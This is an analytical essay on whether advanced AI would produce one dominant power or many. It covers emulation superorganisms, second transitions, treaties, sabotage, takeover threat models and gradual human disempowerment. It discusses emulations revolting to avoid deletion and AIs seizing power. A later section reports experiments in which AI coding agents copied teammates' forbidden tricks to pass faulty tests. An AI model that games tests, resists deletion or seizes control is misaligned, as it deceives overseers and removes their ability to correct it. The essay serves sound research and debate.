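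Bostrom admits that the upheaval could also divide power further, but he still thinks the extra uncertainty is a reason to take a later singleton more seriously. This reasoning works only for someone who initially thinks a singleton is unlikely, since more uncertainty should make someone who expects a singleton less confident.

### A second transition

In Bostrom's main example, emulations come first and do the research that eventually produces a self-improving AI. He calls a later jump like this a second transition, and thinks a breakthrough in nanotechnology or weapons could also cause one. Salamon also described emulation as "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman.

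Bostrom imagines two projects that go through the first transition a few days apart, but slowly enough that neither can dominate the other. Their machines then do research thousands or millions of times faster than people could. At a thousand times human speed, a three-day lead equals more than eight years of human research, so the leader might complete a breakthrough and use it before its rival could respond. Bostrom also thinks the leader would be more likely than a human government to seize power, because it would have superintelligent advice about the consequences.

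The weakest step is the assumption that the breakthrough stays with the leader. Bostrom acknowledges that the effect disappears if spying and copying speed up as much as research does. A rival that would have needed a year to copy an invention at human speed needs less than nine hours at a thousand times that speed. The outcome therefore depends on how steep the second jump is compared with the general pace of events, and any given jump is less steep by that measure when everything moves faster.

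Hanson's objection to the first transition should also apply to the second. The leader would still have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and everyone else would now have very fast researchers too. This is an inference from his position, but he came close to making the argument in his debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had said that an economy of AIs that shared improvements was unlikely, and that humans could not join one if it developed, because nobody can just install a better cortical algorithm in a human brain. The limits of human brains are a good reason to think humans would fall behind, but they don't explain why the AIs would fail to share with one another. Hanson responded by asking why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the others in a society with AIs and perhaps emulations, and why an unfriendly AI would use its discoveries for war instead of trade.

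A few days earlier, Hanson had listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if early wins make later ones easier. It narrows if competitors buy from one another, if information leaks, or if shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Hanson thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more evenly than those from early biological innovations, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky wanted to add design differences to the list, since competitors with very different designs will also differ more in how well they do.

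Yudkowsky's addition makes Bostrom's example a hard case for Hanson. Emulations would all be scanned brains running on similar computers, so a better way to run one would probably work for the others. But an AI with an entirely new design might have little in common with anything its rivals owned.

Nobody has built emulations, but several companies with similar AI systems are in much the same position as Bostrom's surviving powers. If one of them made its AI's self-improvement self-sustaining, it might go through a second transition while the others were still on the first. Anthropic may have taken about a year to catch up with OpenAI on reasoning models. A similar delay would matter far more if the leader's AI were doubling in capability every few weeks.

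### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that ordinary competition among emulations could concentrate power even without a new breakthrough. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that are all willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

A group of emulations whose members accept deletion can get much more work out of the same computers. People work at their best only some of the time, because they get tired, bored and distracted. An employer could save an emulation in its best state, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards to make room for the next. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks of less than an hour. For a longer job, the employer could have a copy learn what it needed, save it again, and start each part of the work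 from that version.

The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. It could experiment on the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments would be practical only if the group could delete the failures. But emulations that cared mainly about themselves would rather escape than be deleted.

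Shulman gives several reasons why some people's copies might agree to be deleted and replaced with the previous night's copy. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not remaining the same person. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought the person survived, and slightly fewer thought the person died. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard being deleted and replaced as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do.

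The survey covers only copies that continue a person's own life, not "siblings" made from the same original. But Shulman thinks that even someone who cared only about her own future copies would want them to care about one another. If A makes B and C, and cares equally about both, A's wishes are best served if B and C also care equally about both.

Copies start with the same motives, but these may diverge as the copies have different experiences. A superorganism prevents this by deleting each copy after a limited time and starting a fresh one from the same saved state. It can test that saved state as thoroughly as needed before making any copies, so it can create any number of workers whose loyalty it has already checked. These workers don't compete for promotion or steal from the group. They also don't make unauthorised copies of themselves, so the group can profit from its improvements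 without depending on patents or the police.

Competition would then favour these groups. Suppose the hardware for an hour's work costs $5 and an ordinary emulation earns just enough to pay for it. If a superorganism's members do 10 percent more work on the same hardware, the group can pay up to $5.50. Once its bids push the price above $5, ordinary emulations can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily come to dominate an unregulated market. A country could ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, it would soon fall far behind one that allowed them.

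Such groups might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other completely by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Individuals who valued their own lives would see this as a disaster, but for a superorganism it would be no worse than everyday deletion, because it could replace the lost members as it built new hardware. Bostrom points out that backups would make retaliation less frightening for digital minds in general. But the victim could keep backups too, so a first strike would be much less likely to destroy it completely.

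Bostrom adds that the members of a superorganism only have to share a final goal and need not be copies of one person. Whoever builds one therefore needs at least a partial solution to the problem of controlling AI systems' goals. The argument can then cover other kinds of AI. Shulman (2010), in an Oxford seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, had already presented it as an argument about intelligent software in general.

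Developers run today's language models in a way that resembles part of Shulman's scheme. Each session usually starts from the same trained model and ends without changing it. This limits how different the copies can become, but it doesn't make them loyal to the company that runs them, or even good at working together.

The argument is weakest where it moves from many superorganisms to one. Selection might eliminate ordinary workers and still leave a thousand superorganisms of equal size. Loyalty within a group does not unite it with the others. In Shulman's paper, uniting them requires either conquest or an agreement among the groups.

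### How far does loyalty scale?

Hanson replied to the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a little better than strangers, and that organisations might therefore be somewhat larger, but he saw no reason to expect one that covered the whole civilisation.

Hanson points out that both evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty mostly on a small scale. For example, the parts of one brain share goals more fully than the members of a species do, and a team shares them more fully than a nation. He thinks shared values are hard to maintain in a large system because its parts adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change in the process. Finding and correcting these changes might take a lot of effort.

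Hanson also argues that shared values do not guarantee good coordination. *Shulman On Superorgs* doesn't list other causes of poor coordination, but the economics of large firms suggests several. Even with perfectly loyal employees, head office may not know what a distant branch knows, two departments may do the same work, or a decision may come too late.

Resetting copies to one saved state could also slow innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into a single mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Bostrom suggests that a group could start from one very versatile person and train separate lines of copies as accountants, engineers and so on, though all the copies would still share that person's talents.

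The objection that minds are difficult to merge applies better to emulations than to today's AI. A company can combine much of what many copies of its current model found out, without merging their minds, by training its next model on records of their work.

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains Shulman describes, and more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy's life would end when it could no longer earn enough to cover its costs. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves against copies of other people, and they could apply the same rules among copies of one person with little extra effort. This fits his other work, which describes clans that compete and trade.

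Hanson and Shulman disagree less about deleting copies than it may seem. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most work to be done by copies that end or retire after a day. He doubts only that copies would need to be devoted to a superorganism to accept this.

### Who would enforce the contracts?

Shulman had questioned Hanson's reliance on markets in two guest posts in November 2008. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he argued that the first project might pull ahead before a market in emulations had time to form. Hanson expected the project to start selling emulations for the revenue. Shulman replied that it could instead sell what its emulations made, such as books, music and computer games, online through an existing company without revealing who had made them. It could also secretly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for the use of their server farms. He thought a government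 would probably seize the project if it found out.

The next day, Shulman supposed that a market had formed after all. In his example, which appears in the Hanson and Yudkowsky book, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live in a Google server farm. A new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of a man called Bob offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so Google is about to delete them. Most other emulations expect the same to happen to them one day, so the Alices have many potential allies. Shulman asked whether the Alices would accept deletion peacefully, or use politics or violence to take what they needed from the owners of capital.

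Yudkowsky had the same doubt. He found it historically unrealistic that emulations with ordinary human drives, who were smarter, faster and far more numerous than humans, would let humans trade them as property for more than a week. Hanson expected early emulations to have too little loyalty to one another to form strong cartels, since even twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

Shulman concluded that Hanson faced a dilemma. If emulations are hard to control, they will probably take their owners' wealth. If owners can control them well enough that whole families of copies submit to deletion, someone could also use a controlled population to create a singleton.

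This is a serious problem for the idea that humans could live peacefully on their investments, but it is a weaker argument for a single winner. If many owners each control their own workers, each can stop the others from taking over. A revolt could also leave the emulations divided among themselves, since the Alices and the Bobs want the same hardware. Agreeing to one's own deletion also takes much less obedience than fighting to conquer the world for someone else.

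### Unification by treaty

The surviving powers could also unite by agreement, which would let them avoid wars and arms races and share out the resources of space without a struggle in which most of them might get nothing. Yudkowsky made a similar case in *Singletons Rule OK* (30 November 2008). He argued that people could create a singleton that did nothing nasty, and that this might be better than many agents who could protect themselves only through constant defence and deterrence.

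Treaties on vital matters often fail because each side fears the other will cheat. Bostrom thinks advanced technology might make promises easier to check, for example through reliable lie detection. But a leader could order subordinates to break the treaty secretly and then have her memory of the order erased. To prevent this, a state could agree to regular tests of whether its officials intend to cheat on any treaty, present or future. The tests would have to start before anyone had arranged a way around them.

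Shulman's paper describes inspectors who would be hard to corrupt. Two states that distrust each other, each run by copies from a different superorganism, set up joint inspection teams with members from both. Each member can raise the alarm independently. The teams can send only short, public messages and regularly return to a saved state, so they cannot pass on military secrets, and each state can therefore let them look anywhere. If many superorganisms joined the scheme, they would in effect become a global singleton.

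Some treaty violations would give the violator such a large advantage that it would not care how the others responded. Bostrom suggests that the parties could jointly supervise the design of an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them, and this agency would itself be a singleton.

The parties would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. An AI might be able to bind itself publicly to reject any deal that gave it less than 99 percent, leaving the others to choose between 1 percent and nothing. The others could protect themselves by first binding themselves to refuse unfair offers, but incompatible commitments could lead to war. Bostrom hopes that everyone would settle on some obvious standard of fairness. If the parties were ever going to reach an agreement, he sees no clear reason why bargaining would delay it for long.

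Verification is the weakest step in this route. As Bostrom acknowledges, better technology also helps people hide things, and digital minds could design a weapon without leaving much physical trace. The parties would also have to be sure of the enforcement agency's goals, which requires far better control over AI than anyone has now. Bostrom hopes the agency's designers would themselves be superintelligent and so more likely to succeed.

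A treaty could also keep power divided. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Yudkowsky listed binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky projects as one factor that would make competitors more equal. Even if a treaty created a singleton, the many parties that made it could go on pursuing their own ends under it. Hanson was arguing against a very different outcome, in which one small project takes over the world.

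### Attack, defence and sabotage

If there is no treaty, much depends on whether the leader can attack before its rivals are able to defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model this in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*. They assume that the first AI able to disable all its rivals will try to do so. Write *L* for how far the second AI lags behind the first, *A* for the time the first needs to prepare an attack, and *D* for the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first AI wins if

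*A* < *L* + *D*

This condition doesn't depend on the length of the takeoff, which Bostrom had compared with the lead. In the model, the takeoff takes equally long for both AIs, so it delays the attack and the defence by the same amount.

In one of the draft's examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence 3. The defence is ready after 18 units on average, well before the attack, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 percent after allowing for uncertainty in all three numbers. With a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. The public models of today's leading companies are less than three months apart. With that lag, the model predicts a single winner if an attack takes less than about three months plus the time needed for a defence.

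Drawing on computer security research, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to take less time than defences. If an attacker and a defender each have time to find only one weakness in a system, the defender is safe only if both find the same one. With more effort, the defender can find and repair nearly all the weaknesses, and may gain the advantage. Advanced AI would help both sides search, so it is unclear which would gain more.

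The model fits the first transition better than the second. After a multipolar start, the other powers would already have capable AI and could prepare defences before anyone made the next breakthrough. This would shorten *D*, but only for attacks they could foresee.

A state that is behind might also stop the leader before the leader can attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which saw a rival about to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, through cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to deter states from trying for dominance. Sabotage requires much less advanced technology than a defence against superintelligence. But the weaker state has to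 notice the danger in time and be able to reach the project, and the leader has to believe that the weaker state would act.

### Would AIs merge into one mind?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge returned to these questions in essays from 2026, and he thinks AIs might avoid many of the problems that limit human organisations. People exchange roughly one word a second, while AIs could exchange their internal states directly at the speed of computers. Employers also have to guard against selfishness and factions, but AI copies with the same goals would need little policing. A leading AI might therefore keep gaining from its size well beyond the point where a human organisation would become unwieldy.

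Millidge still expects several powers to survive if none wins early. In strategy games such as Civilization, a player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually keeps growing until nobody can stop them. Human opponents see this coming and form an alliance. In the same way, an AI that could beat any one rival might lose to several at once. The leader would have to grow extremely fast to win before an alliance formed. Millidge doubts that it would, partly because developers now take three to six months to train a new model.

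He also considers whether competition must eventually favour one kind of mind. In nature it usually doesn't, because success creates openings for others. A very successful predator uses up its prey, and the surviving prey evolve better defences. When many strategies balance one another in this way, stronger competition can make the balance more stable.

General intelligence might be an exception. If a more intelligent AI can do everything a less intelligent one can, and more, it could create its own specialist for every job. The specialists would be like the cells of a body, which do different work but no longer live or reproduce independently. Evans and colleagues use earlier evolutionary transitions to argue against a single giant mind, but multicellular life shows that a transition can also turn many independent organisms into parts of one.

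Millidge says this result depends on strong assumptions. Extra intelligence has to be worth the resources it takes at every level, and nothing important can depend on who already holds a position. The American presidency is a counterexample to the second assumption, because someone cleverer than the president still cannot give the president's orders. Easier communication also has an uncertain effect, because it helps one mind absorb others but also helps separate minds trade.

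He once argued that AI systems would become more specialised as they improved, but he now says the past few years have refuted this fairly convincingly. Large general models have become more dominant, which is some evidence that one design can do many jobs. But several competing companies own such models, so an AI that could replace every specialist would still have to overcome its rivals' general models.

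## Is a world with many AI powers safer for people?

Hanson wanted his objection to change what people do about AI. In 2017, while revising *The Age of Em* for paperback, he wrote that a local explosion was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk so early. If such an explosion is unlikely, most early work on the problem loses its urgency. His argument has five premises:

1. People already live among firms, cities and nations that are much more powerful than any individual, and in a sense smarter.
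2. Law, competition, social norms and politics keep most of these organisations under control.
3. The same checks can keep working when organisations rely on advanced AI.
4. A local explosion would defeat the checks, because one system would be stronger than everyone who might enforce them.
5. A local explosion is unlikely.

The checks in the second premise work even though outsiders neither approve a firm's decisions in advance nor understand its motives. People a firm harms can sue it and its managers, or take their business elsewhere. Others can shun it, and politicians can leave it out of their coalitions. Hanson admitted that these checks sometimes fail, as in wars and revolutions, but no organisation has yet destroyed the world. He also thought developers had good reason to be careful, because whoever loses control of an AI system bears the loss directly.

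Hanson concluded that developers should worry about controlling their own systems, while everyone else could mostly wait. He reasoned that powerful AI might be many decades or centuries away, and that people would learn to control it more easily once early versions existed. Early versions now exist, so his reason for waiting no longer applies, even if all five premises are true.

The third premise is the least secure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws will keep protecting people if AIs have most of the hard power. A court can punish a company today because the police will enforce the court's rulings and managers fear prison. It is much less clear what a court could do to a large population of AIs that also ran the police.

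### Poor people in a rich economy

Bostrom argues in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* that a multipolar world could go badly for people even if property rights hold. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Grace's reading group notes on the start of that chapter, he assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly and with little regulation. Wages then fall to roughly the price of the machine that could do the job, as they did for the copied lawyer, and this may be less than a person needs to live on. The owners of capital receive all the income, which would be enormous, and everyone else depends on charity or the state.

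The economist Tyler Cowen expects machines to keep raising some people's earnings, because rich people will pay for human company, persuasion and encouragement. Grace found it hard to imagine anyone earning more than it costs to run a machine that can do everything a person can. But she was less worried than Bostrom about poverty. In *Superintelligence 18*, she expected humans to do quite well if they had some investments, kept most of them safe from thieves and did not let their population grow too fast. She also quoted a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at age eighteen.

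Bostrom's second worry is population growth. Suppose a common fund gives every mind an equal income, at first a hundred times what it needs to survive. If 1 percent of the minds double their numbers every month and the fund does not grow, everyone, including the 99 percent who made no copies, is down to subsistence in a little over thirteen months. Economic growth would delay this, but a member of the reading group pointed out that even expansion into space could not prevent it forever, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while copying is exponential.

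The problem goes away if parents have to support their copies out of their own wealth. Another member proposed that all the copies of one person share a single vote and a single basic income, so a family that multiplied would make only itself poorer. Somebody would then have to stop large families from taking what belonged to small ones. As a critic of the proposal noted, a power able to enforce any such rule looks a lot like a singleton. This counts against the idea that divided power is safer, because dividing power also makes it harder to enforce the rules that would keep people out of poverty.

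### A rich society with nobody in it

Most inhabitants of such a world would be digital, and Bostrom thinks their welfare might matter more than that of the relatively few humans. It is unclear whether these minds would be happy. They would suffer no injuries, and they would probably like their work if employers selected willing workers. But competition would preserve their happiness only if it helped them work harder.

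Bostrom goes further and argues that competition might eventually eliminate conscious experience. A mind that competes for wages might buy parts of its thinking from specialists, much as a firm outsources its payroll, and give up whatever does not help it earn. That could include conscious experience, if experience uses resources and minds can do profitable work without it. The result, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland with no children", would be a civilisation far more complex and intelligent than ours in which nobody feels anything.

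The thought experiment shows that an economy can grow without doing anyone any good. Bostrom presents it as an extreme case, and it assumes that consciousness uses up resources and is unnecessary. Nobody knows whether that is true. The blogger Scott Alexander was confident of a milder version. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he argued that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves must eliminate love, family, art and hobbies, because none is the most productive use of resources.

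An Econlib reader expected engineers to remove an emulation's self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that engineers could remove to do this while the rest kept working. The reader answered that experiments on emulations would soon change that. Hanson's reply is also less reassuring about other kinds of AI, since they don't start as copies of a conscious brain.

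### Would those lives be worth living?

Hanson himself forecast the low wages, but he denies that they would make life bad. In passages of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson points out that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. He argues that emulations at that level would work most of the time but need not suffer hunger, sickness or hard physical labour, and could look forward to a comfortable retirement.

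Caplan asked why owners would not threaten emulations with pain to make them work harder. Hanson thought employers rarely do this today because pain is a poor motivator in advanced jobs. Caplan answered that they rarely do it because free workers would quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit and feared execution if they failed. I think Caplan is right. An emulation's quality of life would depend at least as much on its right to leave as on its wage.

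Hanson expects humans to become the retirees of the new economy. Emulations would have reason to respect human savings, because they would rely on the same legal and financial systems and would hope to retire too. Caplan objected that emulations would live through thousands of years in a single human year. He estimated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything humans owned, the risk would be around 40 percent per human year.

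That figure requires about a hundred generations a year. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, would go through forty a year, and the risk would be about 18 percent. Caplan made up the 0.5 percent, but the argument still works. A legal system that is very stable by the emulations' standards could collapse within a year or two of human time, and humans depend on it.

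### Forecasts and values

Hanson also argues that every generation loses control of the world to the next. Old people can live on their savings, but wills and contracts have never let them rule their descendants. He thinks this problem would be very hard to solve permanently and is "not obviously worth solving". He compares people who reject a future of emulations to parents about to disown their children, and advises them to study the children's lives closely first.

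The comparison with human children leaves out that machines might have no use for the food, air and climate people need. Children need the same things as their parents, so no earlier generation put these at risk by taking over.

Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed about what would happen. On Econlib in 2016, Hanson rated three futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave 2 to a future in which humans never build AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to one that reaches the age of emulations, and 4.9 to the same future if biological humans die out a year later.

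Caplan was appalled. He was not at all worried that robots would wipe out mankind, but he thought that if they did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and no number of emulations could make up for it. Hanson replied that a loss of a tenth of a point was a huge harm because the whole future was worth so much. He and Caplan disagree about whether emulations count as our descendants and how far their lives can make up for the loss of ours, so better forecasts of wages or growth can't settle the dispute.

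Carlsmith separates the forecasting questions in Hanson's view from the question of values. The forecasting questions are whether the law will restrain AIs, whether AIs trained for human jobs will end up with roughly human values, and whether, as Hanson claims, human values would change enormously over the next few generations even without AI. The question of values is whether people today should try to prevent such a change.

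Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that almost any creature is glad to have been given the values it has, so our gladness proves little. He would ask whether the Greeks would be glad after careful reflection. Aristotle would be glad if he could be persuaded that slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning did much to change people's values, which implies that the Greeks might still be horrified by ours. Carlsmith nonetheless shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future people will value.

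### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by comparing AIs to clever people. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they never do, because they have different interests and do not think of themselves as one group. AIs might likewise end up on different sides of most conflicts. Another reader accepted that AIs might not unite, but thought the outcome for people could be much the same.

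Rivalry among AIs protects people only if some of the AIs need people or care about them. A reviewer of Bostrom's book complained in *Book review*, on the Bayesian Investor blog, that Bostrom had said too little about how humans could bargain for "a habitable niche" among many AIs with unfriendly values.

There is now some experimental evidence on whether AI agents restrain one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated if they used a forbidden trick to pass the faulty test.

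Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of an AI model. About four fifths of them used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the results below are from that model unless another is named. In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted the code.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
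|---|---|
| No teammates' work, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats went on to cheat. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds, but only to 12 percent where planted honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

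These results weaken the part of Hanson's argument that relies on social norms. The agents had a written rule, but they often treated a colleague's success in breaking it as permission. Many copied even a cheat that had been rejected, probably because it showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. Early warnings greatly reduced cheating. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

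Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. A mixture of models might therefore include some that resist cheating. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The experiments also used only programming problems that each had one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The habit did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks obeyed the rule on a second problem. The agents were teammates with nothing to lose from one another's cheating, while a company's AI would have good reason to expose a rival's cheating. The results are therefore weak evidence about competing powers, though they do suggest that many copies of one model add few independent checks.

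### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI seizing power or suddenly becoming more capable. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of national output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

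Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues think a government funded by taxes on AI profits, with machines as police, could do the same. Hanson's checks all depend on people in this way. Competition could even work against people, because a firm that kept human managers in charge might lose to one that let AI make the decisions.

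"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the world, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot meet their basic needs. If a machine economy grows by 45 percent a year, as in Hanson's model, and human wealth grows by 10 percent, then after ten years people are 2.6 times as rich, but their share of the economy is a sixteenth of what it was. People may not notice much wrong until AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

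Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society would rescue another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence both governments and public opinion. If a government taxed AI profits and distributed the money, citizens would depend on the state for income when the state no longer depended on them for revenue. This would protect their living standards but make losing control of the government more dangerous for them.

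One critic, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that people in this scenario lose their wages but keep their property. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AIs earn wages, competition may keep those wages low, or governments can tax them. The critic therefore expected power to concentrate among a few people. Assuming developers had learned to build truthful AI advisers, the leaders of two or three countries and a few companies would have them. Those leaders could agree not to compete themselves out of power. The critic guessed that a world in which everyone lost power, despite well-behaved AI, was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

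The critic tried to construct the best case for gradual disempowerment and imagined about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms. In this scenario, customers buy flattering, slightly untrustworthy AI because it gives them an advantage, and they come to believe whatever justifies using it. The critic found this more convincing than expected. On this account, a handful of powers could coordinate to keep some people in charge, though perhaps very few, while many competitors might be unable to stop.

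Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise and resist, perhaps long before AI can replace them, because they act on what they believe is coming. In the same way, depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He does not think this resistance makes the future safe, since the conflict could be very destructive.

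Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect companies and states to use their growing power to weaken it. Strikes and tax revolts work only while employers and governments need the people who take part, so resistance has a much better chance before AI has replaced most workers.
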